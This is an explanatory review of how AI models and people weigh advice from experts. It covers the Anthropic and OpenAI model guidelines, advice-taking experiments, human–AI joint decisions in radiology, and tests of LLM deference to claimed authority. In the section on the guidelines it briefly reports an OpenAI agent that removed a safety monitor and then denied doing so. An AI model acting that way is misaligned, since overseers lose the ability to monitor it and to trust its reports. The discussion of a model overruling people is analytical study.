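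They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model of the person is missing something. One natural way to infer the person's aims is to assume whichever aims make the orders so far most likely. Some set of aims will usually fit a single order, so a robot using this method should almost always obey the first one. If it is about to disobey the first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

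These results come from proofs and simulations of an idealised person, not from tests with real people or language models. The simulated person makes random errors in pursuit of fixed aims, whereas real people change their minds. The model also scores only whether people get what they want, and gives no value to choosing for oneself. A robot that overruled a patient would therefore get a perfect score if it picked the treatment the patient truly preferred.

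The result is still a reason for caution when a model is strong on facts. Reading scans more accurately doesn't make a model better at judging what a patient wants, and a model that relies on its accuracy as if it did will overrule people in the cases where they know something it left out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explicitly separates belief from decisions. Askell and colleagues say that being safe does not require Claude to defer to the people it works for about what is true or good. Claude can also refuse to take part in something it considers seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would. The constitution does restrict how Claude acts on a disagreement. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline, but it may not deceive people, sabotage the work, secretly hold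 back effort or resist being shut down.

The constitution leans towards independence from experts. It says that seeking the truth can take courage, including the courage to disagree with experts, and it asks Claude to follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies take another position. It also asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional who knows the limits of their own expertise. These instructions fit the added-evidence view better than Zagzebski's, but the constitution doesn't specify how much an expert's record should count.

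Under its constitution, Claude should respect users' right to make choices about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic's argument for human oversight also applies even when Claude is right. Claude might be confident, and even correct, that some drastic action would be good, but people don't have its evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway.

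OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 reaches similar conclusions through a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

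In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against two opposite failures. One is following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, which makes a model least useful in situations nobody foresaw. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with the model's. This second failure is close to that of the robot with missing features. The Spec says the model should raise what the person may have overlooked, check with them when it expects they would not endorse the request on reflection, and leave the choice to them. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

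The Spec also lets users ask the model to argue for a particular side, but as Newsroom America reports, the model should not assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

The companies differ most over refusals. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's own ethical judgment, within a few firm limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against letting models use their own view of what is good to choose which instructions to obey, and the Spec relies more on boundaries OpenAI sets in advance. Mowshowitz sees a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character, and thinks the new Spec has widened it.

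The difference would hardly matter in the scan example. If the specialist is responsible for the report and tells the model to file the scan as clear, both documents suggest that the model should file it and say that its own estimate of the chance of disease is higher than the specialist's. The documents are more likely to differ when a request is legal and within the user's authority but seems wrong to the model. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several principles already agree on, so they give little guidance in difficult cases like these.

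Neither document is proof of how the models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Under the Spec, models should support oversight and be open about what they do, but a week before publishing it, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

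## How people weigh advice

In the earlier tumour example, the specialist's measurement should have received 69% of the weight and the model's 31%. Many psychology experiments on similar situations have found that people usually move too little towards an adviser's estimate, which reduces their accuracy most when the adviser is better than they are.

### The judge–adviser experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant called the judge makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their own answer and another drawn at random from 50 earlier students' answers. Each final answer with a below-average error earned a bonus of about 30 US cents, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

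Researchers measure the influence of the advice by the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

One question is when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose the judge first says 1905, sees that the adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885. The weight on the advice is −20/−75 = 0.27. The weight would be 0 if the judge kept the first answer and 1 if the judge adopted the adviser's. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight on this question is 0.48.

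The measure is undefined when the two estimates are the same and erratic when they are close. A judge who says 1905, sees 1904 and switches gets a weight of 1 for a change of one year. When a judge moves away from the advice, researchers usually record the weight as zero, which inflates the average. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weights by regression instead of calculating a ratio for each answer.

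The formula also assumes that a sensible final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. That is reasonable for dates but not for probabilities. If the model gives an 88% probability of disease, the specialist's agreement alone would imply 94%, and their errors are independent, the combined probability is 99.1%. The weight of advice is then about 1.9, a value that researchers often discard.

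The average weight people give advice can hide what individuals do. A mean of 0.3 could come from judges who all move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from a group in which three in ten adopt it and the rest ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several studies and found that the judges in each formed three clusters, those who declined the advice, those who adopted it and those who compromised. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies judges more often declined the advice. Full adoption, which is deference in the strict sense, was fairly rare.

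### How much weight people give

In Yaniv's study, students estimating dates gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it an average weight below 0.5. Their advisers were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years compared with the students' 56. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

Even so, the advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17, the difference between 0.44 and 0.27, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Between people of similar ability, most of the benefit comes from giving some weight to a second opinion, and the exact amount matters much less.

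Earlier experiments found similar discounting. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Participants moved about 20–30% of the way towards the adviser's judgment. They took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, by an amount that depended on the difference in experience. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility, a motive unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

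Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants discounted both good and poor advice, though they responded to its quality. Advisers gained reputations quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to earn. Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. If an adviser is right either 94% or 88% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 94% by only 1.07, while one mistake halves them.

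Pooled results from 53 articles, covering about 17,300 participants, give a higher average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because studies that found small weights seem to be missing from the published record. Judges gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers the researchers presented as good, 0.37 to advisers the researchers said nothing informative about, and 0.32 to advisers the researchers presented as poor. People also take more advice when a task is hard or they are less confident in their own answer.

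A weight of 0.48 is close to equal weighting, but a much better adviser should get more. If the model in the tumour example gave the specialist a weight of 0.48, its final error would have a standard deviation of 1.83 mm, compared with a minimum of 1.66 mm at the best weight. With Yaniv's average of 0.27, it would be 2.26 mm, which is 36% above the minimum and worse than the specialist's own 2 mm. If the model and the specialist were equally accurate, a weight of 0.27 would put the error only 10% above the minimum for that case.

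Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in an experiment, reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. They showed 89 people a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way it was drifting and how sure they were. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence before deciding. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, including one more accurate than the participant, one less accurate, and one whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. For each decision, the researchers calculated how best to use everything the participant knew.

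Participants adjusted to the different advisers and generally became more accurate, but they gave too much weight to their own answers and confidence. They fell furthest short of the best possible result with the better advisers. The errors persisted in the second experiment, even though the researchers told participants how accurate and how well calibrated both they and the adviser were. So giving people good information about track records doesn't ensure that they will use it well.

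### Advice that is far from one's own estimate

In a second experiment by Yaniv, 48 students received advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own answers. The half who knew more history gave the nearest advice a weight of 0.33 and the most distant 0.17. The other half gave distant advice about as much weight as near advice. Their error fell by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable half.

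When a judge and an adviser disagree widely, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a judge who is usually right will tend to suspect the adviser. That suspicion is often correct if the adviser is a random stranger, but it can be a serious mistake if the adviser is a specialist. A specialist who has read the surgical notes, for example, may disagree with a model most strongly about the patients whose notes the model can't see.

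### When averaging beats choosing the better judge

A judge who doesn't know what weight to use can average the two estimates or choose one of them. Suppose neither person tends to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the better judge's error variance is b and the worse judge's is w, the average of their estimates has variance (b + w)/4. Averaging beats relying on the better judge when

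(b + w)/4 < b, or w < 3b

Averaging two judges' estimates is more accurate than using the better judge's alone if the worse judge's error variance is less than three times the better judge's. In the tumour example, the specialist's variance is 4 and the other reader's is 9, a ratio of 2.25. The average has a standard deviation of 1.80 mm, compared with 2 mm for the specialist alone.

Correlated errors make averaging less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the average in this example becomes slightly worse than the specialist's estimate alone.

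Choosing also requires knowing who is better. If the worse reader's standard deviation were 4 mm instead of 3 mm, the variance ratio would be 4, and always following the specialist would beat averaging. But someone who is unsure which reader is the specialist, and picks correctly with probability q, has an expected squared error of 4q + 16(1 − q), compared with 5 for averaging. Choosing then beats averaging only if they pick correctly more than about 92% of the time.

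Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compare both strategies with weighting by a judge who may misperceive the difference in ability. Applying their formulas to the tumour example, with the model as judge, gives these standard deviations:

| Strategy | Model knows how accurate each is | Model overrates itself threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by perceived accuracy | 1.66 mm | 1.92 mm |
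| Averaging | 1.80 mm | 1.80 mm |
| Choosing the apparently better judge | 2.00 mm | 3.00 mm |

In the last column, the model estimates the specialist's error variance at 4/3 of its own, but the true figure is 4/9. If it chooses one answer, it chooses its own and gains nothing from the specialist. Weighting reduces the loss because the specialist still has some influence, and averaging is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

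People who receive advice often choose between their own estimate and the adviser's instead of averaging the two. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), participants chose one estimate in nearly half of cases, averaged in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. Soll and Larrick's analysis favours averaging in most situations, except where differences in ability are large and easy to identify. Choosing has a further advantage when both people share a bias, since averaging can't remove it.

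None of this applies directly to a yes-or-no reading of a scan, because there is no midpoint between yes and no. The hospital can average probabilities, but it still has to choose one answer.

### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimates but get only a number from the adviser, so their own estimates seem better supported. This explanation fits the results from Yaniv's first group of students, in which the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. The more knowledgeable students could presumably recall more evidence for their answers.

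But people discount advice even when their own reasons can't be guiding them. In Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw each estimate again beside another participant's. On one question, the researchers secretly labelled the person's own estimate as the other participant's and an arbitrary number as the person's own. The 76 people who didn't notice still tended to favour the number labelled as their own. If they had been relying on their original reasons, they should have favoured the supposed advice. They might have invented reasons for the number on the spot, but this is less likely because time pressure did not reduce the effect in another experiment.

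Another possible cause is anchoring, in which the judge starts from the first estimate and adjusts too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* objects that people discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the task and so have no first estimate to act as an anchor. The clusters at 0 and 1 are also hard to explain as insufficient adjustment. However, Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) in which people who had not yet formed an opinion used other people's estimates with little bias, so having an opinion of one's own clearly matters, even if anchoring is not the reason.

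People's belief that they are better than their advisers does not fully explain why they discount advice. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that judges overrated themselves but still discounted advice after the researchers accounted for this. People often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, yet averaged when combining two estimates from others, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy.

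Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to discount advice as a defence against others whose interests differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this tendency. This would explain why a label alone can trigger it. However, their experiments mainly weaken the other explanations and don't vary the adviser's interests. Participants in the dot experiment also discounted artificial advisers, so the defence would have to operate even when an adviser has no apparent interests.

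### A judge that is usually right

The explanation based on access to reasons applies most directly to an AI model. If the specialist tells the model only that a scan is clear, the model has its own evidence for disease but not the specialist's evidence against it. The model would reduce this imbalance by asking for the specialist's reasons or consulting their record.

A model that is better than people at most tasks could still overrate itself on rare scans. Human experts may make a similar mistake. Rebholz (2023) found that experts gave advice significantly less weight than laypeople did, and that only experts showed strict egocentrism.

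A model that writes down its answer before seeing the specialist's could anchor on its own. The hospital shouldn't avoid this by showing the model the specialist's reading first, because it needs the separate first answer to keep a fair record. It could instead give both readings to a fresh copy of the model without saying which one came from a model, as in the task where Soll and Mannes's participants averaged. It would still need to tell the copy how accurate each reader is on rare scans.

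The evolutionary explanation does not directly apply to a model, which did not evolve among rivals, but training could produce similar behaviour. A developer who penalises a model whenever it gives way to a confident user might teach it to distrust users in general, including the few whose record justifies changing its answer.

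## What happens when people and AI systems decide together

People who put too little weight on good advice end up less accurate than their adviser. The same can happen when the adviser is an AI system. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people and AI working together. In the pooled results, people usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

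Most researchers hope for complementarity, a joint result better than the person or the AI would achieve alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that this standard is only relative, so two very poor judges can meet it by doing slightly better together. It also ignores how much time the collaboration takes.

### The pooled experiments

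Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments on people working with generative AI. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size is one measured difference between two ways of doing a task, and a single experiment can supply several. The measure is Hedges' g:

g = (average joint score − average comparison score) / standard deviation of the scores

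with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. Dividing by the standard deviation puts accuracy, speed and writing quality on one scale. If people alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 75.

People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average joint result is better than about 70% of the results people got alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. In those studies, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On average, then, anyone who knew which was better would have done better to use that one alone.

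The second comparison is slightly biased against the pair. Researchers identify the better party from the same scores they then compare with the pair's, so when the two parties are close, luck inflates the score the pair has to beat. But with 50 results for each party and no true difference between them, this would lower g by only about 0.08.

People and AI did better together when they divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. Both improvement over people alone (p = 0.005) and complementarity (p = 0.031) were greater in these experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided labour may have differed from the rest in other ways.

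The paper lists other limits. About 94% of the variation in the complementarity results reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen at any particular hospital. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. However, a second agent, built on another developer's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it were probably well behind those now in use.

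### When the person is the stronger party

An earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the person and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). But when the person alone was better than the AI alone, the pair did better than both (g = +0.46), which seems encouraging for the specialist. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

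Two tasks from one group of researchers show the difference. Both had the same design, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If their errors were independent, the person, the AI or both were right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so combining their judgments could have improved accuracy a lot on both tasks. People achieved most of that possible gain on the birds and none of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, but they did not test this directly.

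The 2026 data do not clearly repeat the gain. Working with AI improved on people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was (p = 0.007). The first result is unsurprising, because people have more to gain from a better assistant. The second is more important here. When the person is stronger, improvement over people alone is the same quantity as complementarity, which is improvement over the better of the two. That quantity was 0.46 in 2024. With generative AI it seems to be smaller, and it may have disappeared.

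Some of the losses may come from how researchers design these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which researchers told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. The effect size g was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with g at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. An explanation may help people mainly when they can find out whether it led them to the right answer. But no experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the difference could have another cause.

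### Who has the last word

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When a model takes a specialist's advice, the model makes the final decision after seeing the person's input.

In the 2024 results, a stronger decider gained from a weaker adviser, while a weaker decider did worse than the adviser would have done alone. If the same holds for models, the hospital should hand rare scans to the specialist, because the model would be the weaker decider on them. But the deciders in these experiments were nearly all people. A model might make different mistakes, either because it doesn't discount advice as people do or because it gives way too easily. The experiments also compared averages over whole tasks, whereas the specialist is better only on one known class of cases.

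Showing someone else's answer to whoever makes the final decision does not ensure that they will use it well. The hospital should therefore compare the joint result on rare scans with the specialist's own result, not just with the model's.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop without knowing future demand. A standard ordering formula and a language model could recommend quantities. The score was profit as a share of what the shop would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

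| Who decides | Who advises | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Model | Formula | 0.482 |
| Model | Formula, and a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula and model | 0.534 |

The best arrangement let the person make the final decision. When the model decided with a person's advice, it scored slightly lower than it did without a human adviser, though the difference could be chance. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a model benefits from taking a person's advice.

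However, this comparison does not cleanly test who should decide, because the people who decided could correct every order, while the people who advised could write to the model only every four periods. Nobody had chosen the advisers for their record either, and with the formula's help they scored no better than the model. Baek and colleagues accept that stronger models or more frequent guidance could narrow or reverse the difference.

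People contributed when they noticed a problem the model had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model didn't always account for this, and people ordered more than it recommended.

People who decided with the model's advice scored on average 10.2% higher than the model alone or people without the model, whichever did better, though the people without the model still had the formula. This average gain doesn't prove that any player did better than both the model and their own play without it. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group's average would rise even though each player had only matched the better of the two.

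Baek and colleagues compare two distributions of scores to show that this isn't the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of people would score at most 0.5 if each could use the better of their own result and the model's, but only 30% score at most 0.5 when working with the model. Then at least 40% of people must have scored higher with the model than either they or the model did alone. In the three games, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%.

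### Asking for part of a judgment

A model can also ask a person about one part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Should Humans Step In?* on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The aim was to predict each paper's average reviewer score.

When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to score papers directly, its scores differed from the reviewers' by 1.91 points on average. They then had it rate ten aspects of each paper, such as originality, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the reviewers' scores from those ratings. The error fell to about 0.7. Adding the reviewers' judgment of one well-chosen aspect brought it below 0.55. With two or three human judgments added, predictions based on two GPT models were as accurate as predictions from all ten human judgments.

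The most useful aspects to ask about were those that affected the final score and that the language model's ratings couldn't predict. The method most often chose originality and the rigour of the evidence. Choosing aspects by how much the language model and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree worked less well, because some of those disagreements hardly affected the score. By the same reasoning, a model reading scans might ask the specialist only what a feathered edge means, if the diagnosis depends on it.

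The study somewhat overstates the value of human input. About 90% of the improvement came from correcting the language model against past scores, which required no new human judgment. The prediction target was also the reviewers' own opinion rather than an independent measure of quality, so their other judgments were bound to help predict it. Finally, a language model extracted those judgments from finished reviews, and nobody asked the reviewers individual questions.

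### Radiologists with AI

Radiology is closer to the hospital example, although in these studies the radiologist decides. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues on how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Estimates from the data suggest the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as people do with human advisers.

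People can become more willing to accept an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all.

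Patient mortality did not change, and the other results measure agreement and speed rather than accuracy. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Once they can see the AI's answer while reading a scan, their reports no longer show what they would have concluded alone, which is another reason for a hospital to keep collecting separate readings.

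### When joint gains are possible

Even two perfectly calibrated judges can do worse together than either would alone. Suppose a specialist and a model are each right on 80% of a set of scans. The specialist always reports 80% confidence. The model reports 90% confidence on half the scans and 70% on the other half, and it is right at those rates. The hospital follows whichever is more confident, so it uses the model on the first half and the specialist on the second.

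| | Model right | Specialist right | Hospital's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 90% confident | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Model 70% confident | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| All scans | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The specialist is right on 80% of cases on average, but accuracy differs greatly between the two halves. The hospital consults the specialist on the half where the specialist is less accurate. If it consulted the specialist on the other half instead, it would be right on 85% of cases.

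Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem affects any fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities for a yes-or-no question into an answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. For each such rule, there is some situation in which every party is calibrated but the rule is less accurate than the worst of them. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party are all rules of this kind.

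The proof starts with a rule that doesn't always follow the specialist. Such a rule rejects the specialist's answer at some combination of probabilities, and one can construct a set of cases with that combination in which the specialist is right. Constructing such a set for each party and joining the sets produces a situation in which the rule is less accurate than every party.

The one exception is when a calibrated party reports exactly 0% or 100%. Such reports are always right, so the rule can safely follow them. Even 99.9% isn't enough, because a party's confidence may be accurate overall but wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

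The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee joint gains. It describes the worst case, so such gains may still be common. Peng and colleagues identify independence between the parties' predictions as one thing that can help, and data on how their answers and the outcomes are related as another. Adding log-odds relies on that independence, and the hospital's case-by-case record provides that kind of data.

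Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what the final decisions must then achieve. Suppose that whenever the two parties agree, their shared answer stands. The joint result can differ from the AI's only when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, and each such case adds or loses one right answer. The same is true in reverse:

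joint total − AI's total = times siding with the person was right − times it was wrong

joint total − person's total = times siding with the AI was right − times it was wrong

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. If the person is more accurate than the AI, comparing the pair with the person is enough, because a pair that beats the person also beats the AI.

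The specialist was right on 47 of the fifty rare scans. The model disagreed with the specialist on seven scans and was right on two of them. If the model made the final decision and overruled the specialist on three scans, including those two, the joint total would be 47 + 2 − 1 = 48. If it overruled the specialist on all seven, the total would fall to 44, the model's score on its own.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical datasets. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw a real or simulated AI system's answer, and then made a final decision.

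| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Doctors kept their answer against the AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
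| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

In the last three tasks, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the doctors or the AI alone. These are also the only tasks in which the doctors started out more accurate than the AI. That matches the 2024 meta-analysis, although the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is based on only 288 decisions.

Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the doctors corrected the AI too often in the other four tasks. They kept their own answer in 74% of disagreements and were wrong in 57% of those cases, so simply adopting the AI's answers would have served them better. This is nearly the opposite of the "dominance trap" that the researchers blame for these results, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A model that is weaker than the specialist on rare scans, but usually keeps its own answer, would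 lose accuracy as these doctors did.

To overrule the specialist only when it should, the model needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Even a calibrated model scores only 0.5 if it reports the same confidence on every scan.

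They derive a formula for the accuracy of a pair that always follows whichever party is more likely to be right. With a specialist who is right on 94% of rare scans, it gives these results:

| Model's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.76 | 94.9% |
| 88% | 0.92 | 96.9% |
| 82% | 0.92 | 96.3% |

The model in the last row is six points less accurate than the one in the first, yet it adds more to the specialist's judgment. As with the earlier case-by-case rule, the gains would be smaller if the specialist and the model both tend to err on the same scans. Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people, who used advice from an AI assistant to judge which colour was most common among moving dots. People made better decisions when the assistant's confidence was more informative, and sometimes a less accurate assistant helped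 them more than a more accurate one.

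## How language models respond to experts and to records

A model that decides on rare scans with the specialist's help has to give the specialist's answers the right weight. It may have only the specialist's qualification as a radiologist to go on, or it may also have a statement that the specialist is right 94% of the time, or the fifty scored scans. Researchers have tested how language models respond to each kind of information, but seldom to more than one kind at a time.

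### The word "expert"

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about short passages, 300 that needed several steps of reasoning and 300 about morals. The researchers told the models that up to nine friends, "domain experts" or other language models had all given the same answer. They picked that answer at random, so it was right half the time regardless of who had supposedly given it.

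When all nine advisers were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Morals | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the models about as much as other language models did. Some of the wrong answers that matched the advice were not caused by it, because the models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice, and on a yes-or-no question a wrong answer always matches a wrong adviser's. Allowing for those errors, nine language models misled them on roughly one reading question in twenty, and nine experts misled them on about one in four.

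This doesn't prove that the models trusted experts too much. The researchers knew that the advice was worthless, but nothing in the prompt revealed it. If nine experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their shared answer should shift the log-odds by 9 × 1.39 = 12.5. In Llama, the only model whose probabilities Bajaj and Tiganj could read, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 8.0 on reading questions, compared with 3.7 for nine language models and 2.3 for nine friends. A shift of 8.0 is cautious if the experts are real and independent but far too large if somebody made them up, and the model had no way to check.

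In a second experiment, models saw opposite answers from one expert and one language model. They changed their original answer on only 7% of reading questions, but 91% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When a friend replaced the expert, only 40% of changes were towards the friend's answer.

### Higher and lower ranks

Models also distinguish between ranks of expert. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine to eleven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. After each question, they added a single line stating that a particular person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

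DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B got 54% of one set of medical exam questions right without help. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 2 percentage points if it came from a first-year student, 3 from a third-year student, 9 from a chief resident and 36 from a physician. A right suggestion from a physician raised it by 38 points.

Following the physician makes sense for a model this weak. Given the physician's suggestion, the model was right 92% of the time when the physician was right and 19% of the time when the physician was wrong, so it gained overall as long as the physician was right on more than 48% of questions. The gap between the top two ranks, 36 points for the physician and 9 for the chief resident, is harder to defend. A chief resident has finished medical school and supervises other trainees, and is probably much closer to the physician on exam questions than that gap suggests.

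The size of these effects is uncertain for some of the other models. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 26% on the same medical questions without a suggestion, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy rose even when the first-year student suggested a wrong answer. Adding a suggestion may have changed how some models handled the question, regardless of the rank it named.

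The follow-up *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used only questions that the models had answered correctly without help. A wrong hint from a physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

Writing out their reasoning did not reliably protect the models from adopting an expert's wrong answer. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient without insulin would have low bicarbonate in the urine, but then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate. Anyone checking only the reasoning would have thought the model had reached its own conclusion.

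### Giving way when unsure

A model that gives way to an expert only when it is unsure may be weighing advice properly. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to distinguish this from sycophancy in six models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and in GPT-5.4. They first asked each question up to 100 times and called the model certain if it gave the same answer every time. Then they had it choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch.

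| Questions | Seven models, certain | Seven models, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
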